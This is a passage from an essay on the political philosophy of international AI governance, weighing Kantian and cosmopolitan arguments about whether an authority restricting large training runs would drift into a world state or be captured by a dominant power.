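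One problem is that the upper level must be able to stop a great power from breaking the peace. William Scheuerman, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, argues that some cosmopolitan proposals for supranational institutions copy core features of a state while avoiding the name. An AI authority that could reliably restrain the United States would face the same criticism. Kleingeld suggests a different amendment to Habermas's proposal, which would leave open whether people will ever want a world government and expand global institutions only through fully democratic procedures. This would be a strong safeguard against drift toward a world state, but it is hard to reconcile with technical limits that may need revising every few months.

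Otfried Höffe's minimal world republic would be a state, but a federal one whose members kept most of their powers. It would also be subsidiary, meaning that it would do only what its members could not do for themselves. Preventing a dangerous training run anywhere in the world seems to qualify. But somebody must judge what states cannot do for themselves, and with AI the answer may change each year as training becomes cheaper. If the world republic is the judge, it has the final say over its own powers.

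Fang would reject even a minimal republic if it were supreme. Kant held that a constitution cannot give anyone inside a state the authority to resist its supreme ruler, so in his theory, if the republic exceeded its task, its members would have no lawful defence. This is a weakness in Kant's theory as much as in Höffe's proposal, because states and provinces in modern federations regularly take the central government to court and sometimes win.

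Thomas Pogge proposes dividing sovereignty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his scheme, states would keep ultimate authority in some areas, while central bodies with means of enforcement would have it in others. Many supporters of a strong AI authority want something similar, with a central body deciding on the largest training runs and governments deciding on everything else.

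The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks such a division cannot last, because sovereignty is indivisible. He argues that when two levels of government both claim authority over a question, one of them must be able to decide who handles it and enforce that decision with sanctions. An AI authority would soon face such a case. A model that controls a country's air defences is a matter of national defence, but it may also need a training run above the limit. Tännsjö overstates the problem, since the EU's court and national constitutional courts have disagreed for decades about which has final authority without either having to force a decision. But those courts can put off a decision for years, and there might not be time for that during a suspected race to superintelligence.

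### The case for welcoming a world state

Wendt thinks people would gain from the world state he predicts. States and individuals would lose the freedom to use violence on their own account, but a common authority would recognise and protect all of them. He expects the great powers to resist longest because they already enjoy recognition without having to return it. He expects their resistance to weaken as smaller powers and groups (his examples in 2003 were North Korea and al-Qaeda) become able to do serious harm, because great powers would then find it harder to protect their privileges without an enforceable rule of law.

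Wendt's theory contains a partial answer to Kant. A despotic world state would deny its subjects recognition, so they would keep struggling, and it could not be the stable end of the process Wendt describes. Much depends on whether the weak can keep causing trouble. If dangerous AI becomes cheap, small groups will gain power and the process will speed up. If one government or authority keeps control of the strongest AI, it might be able to suppress every revolt, and its domination could last. Even if Wendt is right that despotism would eventually fail, people might live under it for a very long time.

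Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, a political scientist, argues that a single world government may be more plausible and more desirable than most people think. He notes that even committed cosmopolitans such as Habermas and Martha Nussbaum are reluctant to endorse one. He starts from the dangers of the present system, in which major wars still break out and a conflict between nuclear powers would endanger people far beyond their borders. In an earlier article, published in 2011, he also challenged the claim that global democracy is impossible.

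His argument is a useful correction to anyone who compares a flawed world government with an idealised world of independent states. But it supports a democratic world government that people choose openly, not the unchosen one that critics of an AI authority fear. Even someone who agreed with him could object to a world state that developed by accident from a body whose founders gave it no elections because they thought it would only count chips.

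### One power over the rest

Kant was thinking of states when he wrote of one power outgrowing the others. His phrase suggests that mandate drift may come from a dominant member state, whereas discussions of drift usually imagine ambitious officials in an international headquarters. No international secretariat has ever come close to outgrowing its members, and the evidence on hiring suggests that staff often follow the priorities of the leading member state.

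An authority that one government controls fits Kant's warning much better than a runaway bureaucracy does. Forethought's joint AI project, in which the United States would hold most of the votes, is probably the closest match among existing proposals. The US-Chinese coalition is a less clear case because its two members would be rivals, each with a veto, which resembles the balance of forces that Kant preferred. That balance would protect the two from each other, but it would not protect countries such as Brazil or Nigeria if the two agreed.

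Contemporary philosophers of freedom are similarly divided. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Pettit worries more about domination by powerful states than by international agencies, and he suggests that weaker states form blocs to resist it. Cécile Laborde replies that powerful states also dominate through agencies, by turning their advantages into rules. If she is right, the authority and its strongest member can't be treated as separate threats, because the member may rule through the authority.

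Kant also feared paternal government, which treats its subjects as children who cannot tell what is good for them. He called it "the greatest despotism thinkable". Officials with a mission to save humanity from AI could come to see people this way, particularly if most of the evidence were secret. They would still need a powerful member's help, or an AI of their own, to impose their views on anyone.

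The objection applies at least as well if there is no authority and one country wins the race to superintelligence. One power would then have outgrown the rest, and other countries would have no treaty to appeal to, no vote and no way to leave. Even if the winner were a democracy that its own citizens could still restrain, foreigners would depend on its goodwill. Kleingeld points out that revolutionary France, the Soviet Union and the United States all tried and failed to impose their own idea of republican or democratic government on other peoples.

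Someone who rejects an AI authority on Kant's grounds should therefore also want to prevent any country from gaining that kind of lead. One way is a binding limit on everyone's training, which could preserve the plurality of states that Kant valued. Another is close competition, as long as no country pulls far ahead. Competition needs no inspectors and creates no central body to capture, but Kant would expect it to carry a constant risk of war.
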